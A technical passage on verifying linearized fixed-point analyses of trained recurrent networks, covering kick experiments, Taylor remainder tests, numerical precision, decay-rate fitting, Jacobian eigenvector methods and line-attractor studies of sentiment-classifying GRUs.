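which has a fixed point at 0 with eigenvalue 0.95 and a time constant of 19.5 steps. Kick the state to s, run one step, and convert the ratio tanh(0.95s)/s into a time constant. The right-hand column does the same for a slower unit, with 0.999 in place of 0.95.

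| Size of kick | Implied time constant, weight 0.95 | Remainder after the linear term, weight 0.95 | Implied time constant, weight 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 0.21 | 3.7 |
| 0.1 | 18.4 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 232 |
| 0.01 | 19.48 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 967 |
| 0.001 | 19.50 | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 999.2 |
| Linear prediction | 19.50 | 0 | 999.5 |

A displacement of 0.1 is small enough for the faster unit, with an error of about 6%, but for the slower unit it gives a time constant more than four times too short. The two units have almost the same nonlinearity, but the slower unit's linear decay is weaker, so the nonlinearity distorts its measured time constant more.

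For the slow unit, the linear model predicts that a displacement of 0.1 will shrink by 0.0001 in one step. The remainder is only 0.33% of the displacement, but it is more than three times the predicted decay. An error that is a negligible fraction of the state can therefore make the estimated time constant badly wrong, so the analyst should compare the remainder with the predicted decay per step.

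When the faster unit is displaced by 1, the displacement takes about 6 steps to shrink by the first factor of e, about 15 more for the second and about 19 more for the third. Its late decay agrees with the eigenvalue because the displacement has become small by then, but its early decay is far off. Fitting one exponential to the whole run would give a time constant that describes neither part.

### Checking the remainder

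The ladder also tests whether the Jacobian is correct. For a kick of size s in the direction r, compute

R(s) = |F(h\* + sr) − F(h\*) − sJr|.

If J is right, the constant and linear terms cancel and R is proportional to s², so reducing the displacement size s tenfold reduces R a hundredfold. In the tanh example, R falls a thousandfold because tanh is an odd function and has no quadratic term at zero. If J is wrong in a way that affects r, part of the linear term remains and R falls only tenfold.

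Programmers who compute derivatives of simulations routinely use this *Taylor remainder test*. The *Verification* section of the manual for dolfin-adjoint, a package that differentiates simulations automatically, calls it the fundamental tool for checking gradients. Its worked example halves the size of the displacement three times, and the remainder falls fourfold each time, from 8.8 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.4 × 10⁻⁸. When the example supplies zero as a wrong gradient, the remainder only halves each time. In *Unifying Physical Backpropagation* (2026), the remainder for a correct gradient falls with the square of the displacement's size as that size shrinks by eight powers of ten, after which rounding error stops the decline.

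Only a displacement test like this will catch code that accidentally transposes a recurrent network's Jacobian. The eigenvalues will still be correct, since J and Jᵀ have the same spectrum, but the left and right eigenvectors will be swapped, so every displacement will go in the wrong direction. Kia (2026), in *From Inverse Problems to Adjoint Gradients*, lists a missing transpose among the common errors in derivative code and explains that it produces a remainder that falls in proportion to the size of the displacement. Kia recommends random directions because one random direction exercises every component of a gradient at once. This is also good advice for a Jacobian, because a displacement along a single eigenvector tests only what J does to that eigenvector.

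The linear prediction can pass a one-step test and still fail over the planned run. *Diff-NekRS* (2026) applies the remainder test to complete multi-step runs of a physics solver coupled to a neural network. The exact derivative passed in all 15 held-out directions, and two approximate substitutes failed. In a kick experiment, the equivalent test compares the difference between the kicked and unkicked runs after k steps with Jᵏδ. At an exact fixed point, the remainder should fall with the square of the size of the kick. At a slow point, the base point moves, so Jᵏ is not quite the derivative of k updates, and for small kicks the remainder falls only in proportion to the size of the kick. If the one-step test passes and the k-step remainder falls in this proportional way, the cause is the drifting base point rather than a bug.

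### Rounding

The quadratic decline eventually stops because the computer stores numbers with limited precision. In single precision, the usual format for neural networks, adjacent numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. If a unit in that range is displaced by 0.0001 along a mode with a time constant of 1,000 steps, the displacement should shrink by 10⁻⁷ in the first step. That is less than two of these intervals, which is too small to measure in one step. A longer run lets more decay accumulate, but rounding errors along the slow mode decay as slowly as the displacement does.

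The tanh ladder understates the problem because its fixed point is at zero, where floating-point numbers are closest together. Around an activity of 0.5, a remainder like the one in the table would be smaller than the spacing between floating-point numbers once the displacement fell below about 0.006 in single precision or about 0.000007 in double. Below that size, the slope of R reflects rounding error. cashocs, another optimization package with a built-in Taylor test, warns that results may be inaccurate once the remainder is under 10⁻¹⁴.

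Running the trained network in double precision removes most of the numerical error and requires no retraining. Mo (2026), in *Symmetry, Defects, and Diffusion in Continuous-Memory Recurrent Networks*, studied networks whose updates obey a symmetry exactly by construction, so any measured violation is numerical error. The largest violation was about 3 × 10⁻⁸ in the original single-precision runs, and about 10⁻¹⁶ when Mo reloaded the same trained networks in double precision and slightly perturbed their weights. Park and Rusch also solved for their fixed points in double precision.

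The search for the point has to continue in double precision, because a point found in single precision still has a single-precision residual after the weights are converted.

### Kicks of both signs

Most fixed points of a trained network are not centres of symmetry, and there the quadratic term does real damage. Change the example to a unit whose fixed point is at 0.5 with the same eigenvalue:

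h(t+1) = tanh(1.2667 h(t) − 0.0840).

A displacement of +0.01 gives a time constant of 17.3 steps, and one of −0.01 gives 22.2. A displacement of +0.1 gives 8.5 steps, but one of −0.1 grows by 0.8% in the first step. It grows because the state starts beyond an unstable fixed point, which lies about 0.085 below the stable one. The formula 2/(κτ) gives almost the same distance between the two fixed points, because the neighbouring fixed point is where the quadratic term cancels the linear one.

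Kicking in both directions separates these effects. *GradRepair-ODE* (2026) sets out the algebra for derivatives estimated from two evaluations: expand the function for a positive and a negative step, subtract, and the even terms cancel. If δ₊ and δ₋ are the differences from the control run after kicks of +s and −s, then

½(δ₊ − δ₋) contains the linear and cubic terms, and

½(δ₊ + δ₋) contains the quadratic and quartic ones.

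In the example, the half-difference gives 19.0 steps at size 0.1 and 19.49 at size 0.01, against a prediction of 19.50. It doesn't need the control run, because subtracting one displaced run from the other cancels the control. The half-sum after one step is ½κs², which provides the missing estimate of κ.

Reporting only the half-difference would hide that, at size 0.1, one of the two kicks ended up on the wrong side of an unstable point. The half-difference agrees much better with the linear prediction than the individual runs do, but their time constants are 8.5 and "never", so the pair has left the linear range.

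Kia shows that as the size s of the displacement shrinks in this two-sided estimate, the error from the cubic term falls as s² and the error from rounding rises as 1/s, so a plot of total error against size is V-shaped. In double precision, the best size is about 10⁻⁵ for a function whose values and derivatives are of order 1, and the smallest relative error is around 10⁻¹⁰. In single precision, the same formula gives a best size of about 0.004 and an error of about 0.000015. An error that large in an eigenvalue of 0.999 changes the time constant by about 1.5%.

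### Networks with ReLU units

A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so it is linear on each side of zero. *State dependent computation using coupled recurrent networks* (2008) uses this property to analyse a small network of such units, whose Jacobian is the system's constant matrix while all the units are active. The linearized model is then exact for any displacement that doesn't move any unit across its threshold.

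The upper limit is therefore sharp, and the analyst can calculate it. Let aᵢ be the total input to unit i at the fixed point and wᵢ its row of recurrent weights. A displacement of size s along r changes aᵢ to aᵢ + s(wᵢ·r), so the unit switches when s reaches −aᵢ/(wᵢ·r). With aᵢ = 0.3 and wᵢ·r = −0.5, a positive displacement turns the unit off at 0.6, and a negative one never does. The limit for each sign of s is the value of −aᵢ/(wᵢ·r) closest to zero among those with that sign. At an exact fixed point, a displacement along one eigenvector with λ between 0 and 1 only shrinks, so if it switches no unit in the first step, it will switch none later.

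In a ReLU network, a displacement below the edge of the linear region should leave a remainder of zero to machine precision. The remainder test then has no slope to measure and appears to fail, but this result counts as a pass. The forum thread *DirichletBC Function as control, taylor test fails* describes the same result for a linear problem in the simulation package FEniCS. Above the edge, the remainder grows in proportion to the distance beyond it. The curvature formula is useless on both sides of the edge.

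In a large network some unit will usually be close to its threshold, so ruling out all switches may leave only very small displacements. That rule is often stricter than necessary, because one unit in a thousand changing state alters only one row of the Jacobian in this form of network and may hardly affect the mode under test. Comparing results across the ladder of displacement sizes shows whether it does. If the fixed point lies exactly on a threshold, however, the network has one linear model for positive displacements and another for negative ones, and shrinking the displacement will not make them agree.

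### The sizes that real inputs cause

A displacement that is usable for the test may still be much smaller than those the network's inputs produce. Agreement at very small sizes follows from the definition of a derivative, so a test that uses displacements only up to 0.01 can succeed on a network whose inputs move its state by 0.5. In the first tanh example, the linearization predicts a time constant of 19.5 steps, which is correct for small displacements, but a displacement of 0.5 initially decays with a time constant of about 8 steps, less than half the prediction.

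The size of a natural displacement, the kind an input word produces, is easy to measure. Maheswaranathan and colleagues multiply a word's vector by the network's Jacobian with respect to its input, which gives the word's immediate linear effect on the state, and then use the left eigenvector to find the component along the slowest mode. For choosing a displacement size, the exact difference F(h\*, x) − F(h\*, 0) is better, since it takes one update and doesn't linearize the input. Repeating this over many words gives a distribution of sizes for each mode, and the range of sizes tested should extend at least to those of the strongly positive and negative words. In an LSTM, the hidden and cell vectors can have very different scales, which is another reason to measure size along each mode rather than by the length of the combined vector.

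For some networks, it is natural to measure the displacement in units of the remembered quantity. Mo worked with networks that store two angles and added small defects that make nearby memories drift toward a fixed point. In each case, Mo started sixteen probes 0.08 radians from the fixed point, a little over 1% of a full turn, and recorded when each came within 0.04 radians. In the 41 cases where every probe came that close, the median ratio of measured to predicted half-life was 1.012. The displacement was small compared with the range of the memory but large enough that a user of the network would notice the error.

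The distances from a fixed point that a network reaches in operation can also satisfy the curvature inequality. Sussillo and Barak trained a network to generate sine waves at 51 frequencies. Its trajectories stay far from the fixed point inside each loop, yet on all 51 the linear term was at least twice as large as the quadratic term. This satisfies their inequality, but a quadratic term half as large as the linear one would be too large for measuring a decay rate accurately.

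Park and Rusch took the size of the displacement from the model's own run. They let a looped reasoning model run until its state had entered the linear range around a solution, measured how much of the oscillating mode the state already contained, and restarted it with that amount multiplied by 1, ½ or 0. The run with 0 served as the control, and the run with ½ provided a second size for checking linearity, since a linear response should halve when the displacement does. This method ensures that the displacement is one that occurs naturally, but only in the last stretch of a run. It leaves out the displacements that occur before the state enters the linear range.

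## Running the test and measuring the decay

The test starts the trained network at a fixed point, with and without a kick, and compares the difference between the runs with the response that the Jacobian predicts. In pseudocode:

```
x    = the constant input used in the fixed-point search
F    = trained update of the complete state, randomness off, double precision
h*   = minimum of ½|F(h, x) − h|², continued from the stored point
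J    = Jacobian of F with respect to h, at h* and x
λ, R = eigenvalues and right eigenvectors of J
L    = inverse of R                     # rows are the left eigenvectors

for each unit direction d in [slow, middling, fast, several random]:
    for each kick size s:
        control, plus, minus = h*, h* + s·d, h* − s·d
        predicted = L·(s·d)             # amount of each mode at step 0
        for t = 0, 1, ..., T:
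            D = (plus − minus) / 2
            E = (plus + minus) / 2 − control
            store L·D, predicted, |D| and |E|
            control, plus, minus = F(control, x), F(plus, x), F(minus, x)
            predicted = λ * predicted   # mode by mode
```

D contains the linear response, and E shows how much curvature affected the two displacements. If the eigenvectors are unreliable, repeatedly multiplying s·d by J gives the same prediction without them.

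The input stays at x throughout the test, because a fixed point is defined for a specific input. In *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) searched for fixed points only at zero input, so their Jacobians predict how a displacement evolves while no words arrive. Predicting the effect of a displacement in the middle of a real document requires the Jacobians along the control run.

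The stored point usually needs further refinement after the search. RNNToolkit, a Python package for analysing recurrent networks, has a default tolerance of q below 10⁻¹², which corresponds to a residual of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. With the curvature of 0.1 assumed earlier, that residual can still change the decay rate of a 1,000-step mode by about 14% over one time constant. The search can also end above this tolerance if q stops improving or the search reaches 5,000 iterations. The reported q is for the state one optimizer step before the saved one, so the analyst should recompute the residual at the saved state.

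### Choosing the directions

Testing slow, intermediate and fast modes covers different parts of the spectrum, but some networks have no intermediate modes. In the networks that Aitken and colleagues trained to sort text into three categories, almost all modes decayed within a few words, and two had time constants about as long as an average document. The slow points formed a roughly equilateral triangle. If the triangle were perfectly symmetric, no direction at its centre would be preferred and the two slow eigenvalues there would be equal, so an experimenter would probably have to test the plane rather than two separate eigenvectors.

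Kicks of the same length in random directions serve as a control. In a network of 100 units, a random kick of length 1 contains about 0.1 of any given mode if that mode's left eigenvector has length 1. Most of the random kick should therefore decay with the fast modes, leaving about a tenth of what a kick along the slow mode would leave. If the slow-mode kick fades as much as the random ones do, the computed slow direction has no special role in the real network.

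*When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) shows why this control matters. It tested reasoning models that update their state repeatedly while solving puzzles, using kicks of one ten-thousandth of the state's length in four directions, one of them random. When the model was still working on a puzzle, kicks in all four directions grew until they were as large as the state itself. An experimenter who had tried only one carefully chosen direction could have wrongly concluded that the instability was specific to it.

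For a complex pair, the magnitude of the projected amount tests the decay and its angle tests the frequency, so the run has to last long enough to measure both. A mode with a time constant of 2 steps and a period of 50 turns only 14 degrees before shrinking by a factor of e, so its frequency is hard to check. Park and Rusch studied the opposite case, a slowly decaying oscillation, in looped reasoning models.

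### How long to run

A very short run barely lets a slow mode decay, and a very long one leaves too little of the displacement to measure. Suppose the measured amount at step T has an error of η, as a fraction of the original kick. The relative error in a decay rate calculated from the first and last steps is then about

η · e^(T/τ) · τ/T.

An error of η, expressed as a fraction of the kick, produces a relative error in the decay rate that depends on the run length T. The rate error is smallest when T equals the time constant τ, where it is 2.7η. It is 51η for a run of 0.02τ and 30η for a run of 5τ. For a mode with a time constant of 1,000 steps, an error of 1% of the kick therefore produces a 51% error in the rate after 20 steps, but 2.7% after 1,000.

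The task may be much shorter than the time constant. A mode with a time constant of 1,000 steps should still have 84% of its displacement at the end of a 175-word review. Running for 175 steps tests whether the linear model is accurate enough for the task, and running for 1,000 steps tests the time constant itself. The model's prediction can hold for 175 steps and still fail by 1,000, so it is worth storing the whole curve and reporting both results.

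### Comparing curves and fitting rates

The prediction specifies the whole curve, including its starting size, so the comparison needs no fitted parameters. Smith and colleagues judged linear approximations by the distance between the real and approximate states, divided by the size of the real state. This measure can understate the error in a kick experiment, because the state can be much larger than the kick. If the state has length 5 and the kick has length 0.01, the linear model could miss the entire response and still show an error of only 0.2%.

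Dividing the error by the initial kick gives a more useful measure. Dividing it by the displacement predicted for each step is stricter, and can be too strict late in a fast decay. If the predicted displacement has fallen to 0.001 of the kick and the measured displacement is 0.002 of the kick, the error is 100% of the prediction but only 0.1% of the kick.

Fitting an exponential is tempting because it produces a measured time constant to set beside the predicted one. It can also produce the time constant of the wrong mode. Take the two-unit network from earlier, with eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.99, and kick it along the fast eigenvector with a small error that adds 0.01 of the slow mode. The displacement of unit 1 is then

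0.5ᵗ + 0.01 × 0.99ᵗ.

The two terms are equal at t = 6.7, so from the seventh step onward most of the displacement is in the slow mode. The table gives the time constants found by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of this signal over several ranges of steps. The correct value for the fast mode is 1.44.

| Steps used in the fit | Fitted time constant | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1.55 | 0.999 |
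| 0–10 | 2.1 | 0.96 |
| 0–20 | 4.8 | 0.73 |
| 30–60 | 99.5 | 1.00 |

The last fit is perfect and describes the slow mode. A high R² shows only that a single exponential fits the chosen stretch of the curve.

Projecting onto the fast mode's left eigenvector removes the error here, but in practice that eigenvector will also be slightly wrong. If it picks up 1% of the slow mode, and the slow mode makes up 1% of the kick, the contamination starts at one part in 10,000 and exceeds the fast mode's contribution after 13 steps instead of 7. The safest way to measure the decay rate is to plot the ratio of successive projected amounts at every step. A constant ratio means that a single mode accounts for the measurement, while a slowly rising one means that a slower mode is leaking in or the network is leaving the linear range. Repeating the run with a smaller kick will usually distinguish these two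 causes.

In *Relevant and Irrelevant*, Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026) trained six-layer transformers on sequences from a Markov chain, a random process in which each symbol depends only on the one before. They displaced the first symbol's input along eigenvectors of the chain's transition matrix and fitted an exponential to the effect from layer to layer. These directions suited their question, which was whether the network had learned the chain's own time scales. But they warn that each displacement excites a mixture of the network's modes, and that the fitted rate describes the mixture.

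Their results look like what a mixture would produce. In the data with longer memory, a displacement along a chain mode with eigenvalue 0.81 decayed over 3.95 layers, while one with eigenvalue 0.14 decayed over 6.58, and the overall correlation between eigenvalue and decay length was only 0.44. Haggi-Mani and Rish say that displacements along the network's own eigenvectors would be a cleaner test but are not currently tractable. Size alone should not prevent it, because a state of 64 positions with 64 numbers each has a 4,096 by 4,096 Jacobian, which an ordinary workstation can decompose. The harder problem is probably that the layers have different weights and therefore don't share a set of eigenvectors.

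They kept only fits with R² above 0.75 and excluded curves that rose at first or stayed flat before collapsing, reasoning that these lie outside the linear range. Neither filter is reliable in a kick experiment. The fit over steps 0–10 in the table easily passes the first, even though its time constant is 45% too long. The second can exclude curves that the linearization predicts correctly, because a perfectly linear response can grow transiently.

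### Distance from the attractor

Some experiments measure the state's distance from an attractor instead of the amplitude of each mode. Computing this distance doesn't require left eigenvectors, and the distance remains meaningful when the displacement is too large for the linear model. However, it combines all the modes that lead away from the attractor and ignores movement along the attractor.

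If we treat the slow direction in the two-unit example as a line attractor, the state's distance from the line halves at each step after the kick along (0, 1). This decay suggests that the network keeps no memory of the kick, but the slow projection shows that the network has stored it as a shift along the line.

A search also returns separate points along a line attractor. If neighbouring points are 0.02 apart, a state that has come to rest exactly on the line can still be 0.01 from the nearest one. After a displacement of 0.1, the measured distance could stop shrinking at a tenth of its initial value, which would look like a slow mode. Measuring the distance to the line segment between neighbouring points mostly solves this.

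Haggi-Mani and Rish used cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the kicked and control states, because the states in their networks grow longer from layer to layer. They treat this distance as proportional to the displacement, but for a small angle θ, 1 − cos θ is about θ²/2, so it shrinks as the square of the displacement. If the length of the state is constant, the time constant fitted to the cosine distance is therefore half of −1/ln|λ|, the value predicted from the eigenvalue. This affects all modes equally, so their fitted time constants can still be compared with each other, but not directly with the predicted values.

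### Combining results

A search on a line attractor can return arbitrarily many points. RNNToolkit removes duplicates, but by default it keeps points that differ by more than 0.001. Neighbouring points come from the same weights and have almost the same Jacobian, so tests at 500 of them are not independent.

It is better to space the points evenly along the attractor, compute the ratio of measured to predicted decay rate at each, and summarize each network by its median ratio. The spread between separately trained networks gives the uncertainty. If ten networks have median ratios with a standard deviation of 10%, the standard error of their mean is 3.2%. Treating 500 points in each network as independent would give 0.14%, but the extra precision would be false because it comes only from searching longer for points. Ratios are also easier to combine than time constants, which can differ between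 networks even when each follows its own linear model perfectly.

Smith and colleagues followed this principle for their approximation errors. They trained ten networks from different random initial weights, averaged each network's error over all the time steps in a batch of trials, and reported the mean and standard deviation of the ten averages. When there is only one trained network, as with most large models, the independent unit is the input. Li displaced the state of a looped language model in 32 random directions, with both signs and at three sizes, on 50 prompts with three initial states each. Li combined the three runs of each prompt before estimating the uncertainty, so the sample size was 50 prompts rather than 150 runs. The conclusions apply only to that trained model, and adding prompts would not extend them to others.

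A line attractor may follow its linear model well in the middle but poorly near the ends, where the units saturate. The median ratio can obscure the poor fit near the ends, so it is worth plotting the ratio at each position first.

### Mistakes in setting up the run

The Jacobian of an LSTM has to cover both the hidden and the cell vector. Suppose an LSTM has one unit, whose gates don't depend on the hidden value and keep 99% of the cell value at each step. Its full Jacobian has eigenvalues 0.99 and 0. The Jacobian of the hidden value alone is 0, which wrongly implies that the network forgets everything in one step, when the cell value has a time constant of 99.5 steps. A test that displaces only the hidden value would seem to confirm this error, because that displacement does disappear in one step.

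Many networks train with noise or with dropout, which switches off random units. If either stays on during the test with different random numbers in each run, the runs drift apart even without a displacement. Suppose the noise added to a mode at each step has a standard deviation of 0.01. For an eigenvalue of 0.99, the difference between two runs eventually has a standard deviation of 0.1, enough to hide a displacement of that size. Turning the randomness off solves the problem. If the noise is part of the network under study, using the same random numbers in all the runs cancels additive noise to first order. Sharing dropout masks works less well because the masks change the Jacobian at every step.

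Batch normalization in training mode rescales each example using the others in its batch, so a displaced run can affect a control run in the same batch. Evaluation mode prevents this. Layer normalization acts on each state separately, but if the update normalizes the entire state first and has no path around that step, doubling the state doesn't change the update's output. Then J h\* = 0, and a displacement that only scales the state up disappears in one step. This doesn't show how displacements in other directions decay.

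Changing the numerical precision can also alter a network with normalization layers. These layers add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, and in some software that constant depends on the number format. Li therefore kept the constant at its original effective value when converting a model to higher precision. Comparing one update before and after conversion will reveal any change larger than rounding error.

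### Networks too large for a full Jacobian

In the looped model Li studied, each position in the text has 5,280 numbers, so the state for a 50-token prompt has 264,000. Its Jacobian would take up about 280 gigabytes in single precision. Arnoldi iteration avoids storing this matrix because it uses only *Jacobian-vector products*, each of which takes about as much computation as a few ordinary updates.

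The Arnoldi method starts with one vector and multiplies it by J repeatedly, removing from each new vector the part along the earlier ones. This produces a small matrix whose eigenvalues approximate the outermost eigenvalues of J. A restarted version keeps the most useful directions and discards the rest to limit memory use. Li ran it from two starting vectors, with at most 4,096 multiplications by J per run. Li accepted an eigenvalue only if its relative residual (the mismatch between Jr and λr) was below 10⁻³ and the two starts agreed to within 2 × 10⁻³. All 480 runs passed, and the largest residual was about 9 × 10⁻⁶.

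Li's acceptance limits were suitable for comparing the largest eigenvalue before and after compressing the weights, but they would be too loose for a mode with a time constant of 1,000 steps. An eigenvalue error of 0.001 could make such a mode appear not to decay at all. An error of 10⁻⁵ changes its time constant by about 1%. In a strongly non-normal network, the eigenvalue's error can be larger than the residual, so the experimenter should tighten the tolerance until the predicted curve stops changing.

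Arnoldi iteration finds the eigenvalues of largest magnitude first, so it reaches slow and unstable modes before fast-decaying ones. To test fast decay in a large network, one can take a random direction and use the left eigenvectors to subtract its component along each leading mode. The remainder, δ, should eventually decay faster than all the modes removed, though it may grow at first. T Jacobian-vector products give its full predicted curve, Jᵗδ for every step t up to T, without using eigenvectors.

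### What existing software covers

Published packages work well for the first part of the procedure, finding fixed points and their Jacobians. *FixedPointFinder* (Golub and Sussillo, 2018), which has PyTorch and TensorFlow versions, does this given a trained network, starting states and a constant input. The TensorFlow version accepts an LSTM's hidden and cell arrays together. The toolbox's worked example is a 16-unit LSTM trained on the three-bit memory task.

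RNNToolkit also computes the eigenvectors around a chosen state. The modelling library BrainPy can search for fixed points in both continuous and discrete systems, dropping duplicates, distant outliers and points above a chosen threshold. The package canns has a similar search for BrainPy models.

FixedPointFinder's documented workflow ends with a plot of the points and trajectories, so the user has to write the code for the kicks, the control run, the left projections and the comparison. This is a short program once the Jacobian is available. The earlier steps need more checking. FixedPointFinder's test suite, which compared its results with known fixed points, has not worked since package upgrades in 2022 and 2023. RNNToolkit's documentation lists LSTMs as supported, but its search handles only one layer and passes the network a single state array. PyTorch's LSTM expects a pair, so an LSTM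 probably needs a wrapper. Before relying on any of these packages, it is worth applying one update to a returned point and running the remainder test on its Jacobian.

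## Displacements along fast directions and their effect on the output

If a displacement from a line attractor contains only fast modes, the linearized model predicts that the state will return to the line within a few of those modes' time constants and reach the same point as in the control run. The stored value, which is the state's position along the line, should then be the same in both runs.

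A displacement leaves the stored value unchanged only if its dot product with the slow *left* eigenvector is zero; being perpendicular to the line is not enough.

The prediction also assumes that fast and slow modes are clearly separate. Gu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, trained networks to hold an angle in memory or to update it continuously. In the network they designed, inhibitory units divide the input to the other units. When this network only had to hold the angle, its eigenvalues had magnitudes near 0 or near 1, with none in between. GRUs and LSTMs trained on the updating task had eigenvalues that were spread out, with no clear gap. In such a network, there is no natural boundary between the directions along which a displacement should fade and those that store information.

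For one class of networks, the prediction holds exactly and for kicks of any size. Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, use networks whose activities r follow

τ dr/dt = −r + tanh(W r + W_in u + b),

where u is the input and W has low rank, so the recurrent connections respond only to a few weighted sums n·r. Add a displacement δ for which every n·δ is zero. The tanh term stays the same, which leaves τ dδ/dt = −δ. The displacement decays with time constant τ, never changes the sums, and cannot affect how the network responds to later inputs. A small network of this kind is therefore a good check on the code for a kick experiment. Most trained networks have no such guarantee, and in sentiment classifiers it turns out that displacements off the line do affect later inputs.

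### Words that push the state off the line

The earliest experiment that came close to testing the prediction used input words to displace the state. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo trained a GRU, a gated network like the LSTM but with a single state vector, on Yelp reviews. It classified 95.84% of test reviews correctly, compared with 93.57% for a bag-of-words model, which adds up a fixed weight for each word. Shuffling the words of each review lowered the GRU's accuracy by about 4 percentage points, so some of its accuracy came from word order, which movement along a line attractor by a fixed amount per word cannot explain.

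To find the words responsible, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo used the *input Jacobian* B(h), the matrix of first derivatives of the update with respect to the input, taken at state h and zero input. It gives the immediate effect of a word on a network in that state. For each of the 10,000 most common words, they started from a point h\* on the line, applied the word, and measured how much B changed. The words with large changes included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", and less obvious ones like "zero" and "poisoning". They called every word whose change exceeded a chosen threshold a modifier.

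They then gave the network "extremely" or "not", followed by padding tokens that carry no content. Each word pushed the state off the line, and it returned over 5 to 10 steps. Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variance of these displaced states across all the modifiers. Negating words moved the state to one part of the plane spanned by these directions, and intensifying words moved it to another. The displacement decayed with a mean time constant of 2.6 tokens along the first direction and 4.3 along the second, though this varied by word.

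At those mean rates, 2% of the displacement along the first direction and 10% along the second remain after ten tokens, which fits the observed return. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also conclude that a modifier's influence lasts for tens of tokens. That seems too long, since only 1% of even the slower component would remain after 20 tokens.

These measurements support a fast return to the line, but they are weaker evidence about the stored value. The word "not" may carry some negative sentiment of its own, so the state may return to a different point on the line, and the measured distance from the line would not reflect that shift.

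Another of their experiments gives better evidence that these directions are separate from the stored score. At every step, they removed the state's component within a three-dimensional version of the modifier subspace. Accuracy fell to about the level for shuffled reviews, but in example sentences the network added up positive and negative words as before. Removing three random directions had a negligible effect. Because the removal continues throughout the run, unlike a kick, it gives no decay rate.

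### A toy language with two modifiers

In real reviews, nobody knows exactly how many of the following words "not" should affect, so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo invented a small language with fixed rules. Its ordinary words have values from −2 to 2, "extremely" doubles the value of the next word, and "not" reverses the sign of the next four. They trained a GRU on random 50-word sequences to output the running total at each step. It learned to count "good" as +1, "extremely good" as +2 and "not good" as −1.

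This network also formed a line attractor. The modifier "extremely" pushed the state off the line for one step, and "not" pushed it off for four. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo linearized the network at the fixed points on the line nearest to the displaced states, then measured the angle between each displacement and every left eigenvector. The displacement from "extremely" aligned most closely with a mode that decays very fast, and the displacement from "not" aligned most closely with an oscillating pair of modes.

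To test whether these modes mattered, the researchers removed them from the displaced state and supplied the next word. Removing the one fast mode eliminated the effect of "extremely" on "bad". Removing the oscillating pair eliminated the effect of "not" on "bad", even with neutral words in between. This is strong evidence that the linearization identified the directions the network uses.

It is slightly less clear that each effect comes from one mode alone, because in a non-normal network, subtracting a multiple of a left eigenvector also changes how much of the other modes is present in the state. Subtracting the mode along its right eigenvector would avoid this.

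### How a hidden displacement changes the next word

In the toy network, "not" should leave the running total unchanged, so a readout taken straight after it shows little change. The linear output formula then predicts that "good" will add 1 as usual, but the trained network subtracts 1. The prediction is off by 2, twice the word's normal effect.

The error arises because the input Jacobian is different off the line. If a word x arrives while the state is displaced by δ, the next state is approximately

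F(h\* + δ, x) ≈ F(h\* + δ, 0) + B(h\* + δ) x.

The first term is the displaced state's ordinary return, and the second is the effect of the word. A linear model built on the line uses B(h\*) in the second term, so its prediction of the score leaves out

w · [B(h\* + δ) − B(h\*)] x.

This term is zero if there is no displacement or no word, so detecting it requires both. In the toy network, the linear estimate from the input Jacobian at the displaced state was on average 92% of the word's full effect on the output. Treating the word's effect as linear is therefore a reasonable approximation, provided the derivative is taken at the displaced state.

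Maheswaranathan and Sussillo computed the missing term in the Yelp network for 100 strongly positive and 100 strongly negative words. After "the", it was close to zero for all of them. After "extremely", positive words became more positive and negative words more negative. After "not", the changes were in the opposite direction.

They also found a compact formula for how the input Jacobian changes:

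B(h) ≈ B(h\*) + Σₚ ((h − h\*)·mₚ) Aₚ.

Each dot product measures how far the state is displaced along a direction mₚ, and the fixed matrix Aₚ gives the resulting change in the response to words. The model is called *bilinear* because the added terms are linear in the displacement and linear in the word. One term captured 83% of the variation in the input Jacobian across the modifier words, two captured 96%, and three captured 98%. A few directions are therefore enough to describe the changes, but Maheswaranathan and Sussillo fitted the formula to these Jacobians, so the percentages don't measure how well it would predict the effect of a new modifier.

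The formula implies that a modifier's influence fades as the state returns to the line. With a time constant of 4.3 tokens, a word that arrives five tokens later receives about 31% of the original modification. To test the general idea, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo added 400 modifier words with exponentially fading effects to the bag-of-words model, plus adjustments for the beginning and end of a review. These changes raised its accuracy to 95.63%, closing about 90% of the gap to the GRU. However, they fitted the fading times to the reviews rather than taking them from the GRU's eigenvalues.

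The Jacobian at zero input omits the modification, but the product of the Jacobians along a control run on the actual words includes it to first order in δ. Even this better prediction may be inaccurate for a displacement as large as the one caused by "not".

The experimenter can also measure the interaction directly with four runs: one with neither a kick nor a word, one with only the kick, one with only the word, and one with both. Call their scores s₀, s_k, s_w and s_kw. The combination

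s_kw − s_w − s_k + s₀

should be zero at every step if the effects simply add. In the toy network, with "not" as the kick and "good" as the word, it should be about −2.

A kick with no slow component can permanently change the stored value if a word arrives while the state is returning to the line. The kick can change how far the word moves the state along the line, and this difference can persist long after the kick has decayed.

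### The beginning and end of a review

A brief displacement of the GRU's starting state had a small but lasting effect on its output. Training had placed this state far from the line attractor, where it amplified the first words of a review much as "extremely" would. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo displaced the state once, at step 0, by removing its component in the two main modifier directions, then let the network run without further changes. The network classified 68 fewer test reviews correctly, a fall of 0.17 percentage points, while removing two random directions made no difference. The effect was still present at the end of reviews, long after a displacement with time constants of a few tokens should have decayed.

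Words near the end of a review also count for more, but for a different reason. A positive or negative word initially changes the score by more than its lasting effect, and the excess fades over about 50 tokens. The excess has less time to fade when the word is near the end. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo added 50 padding tokens to every review, the network got 20 fewer test reviews right.

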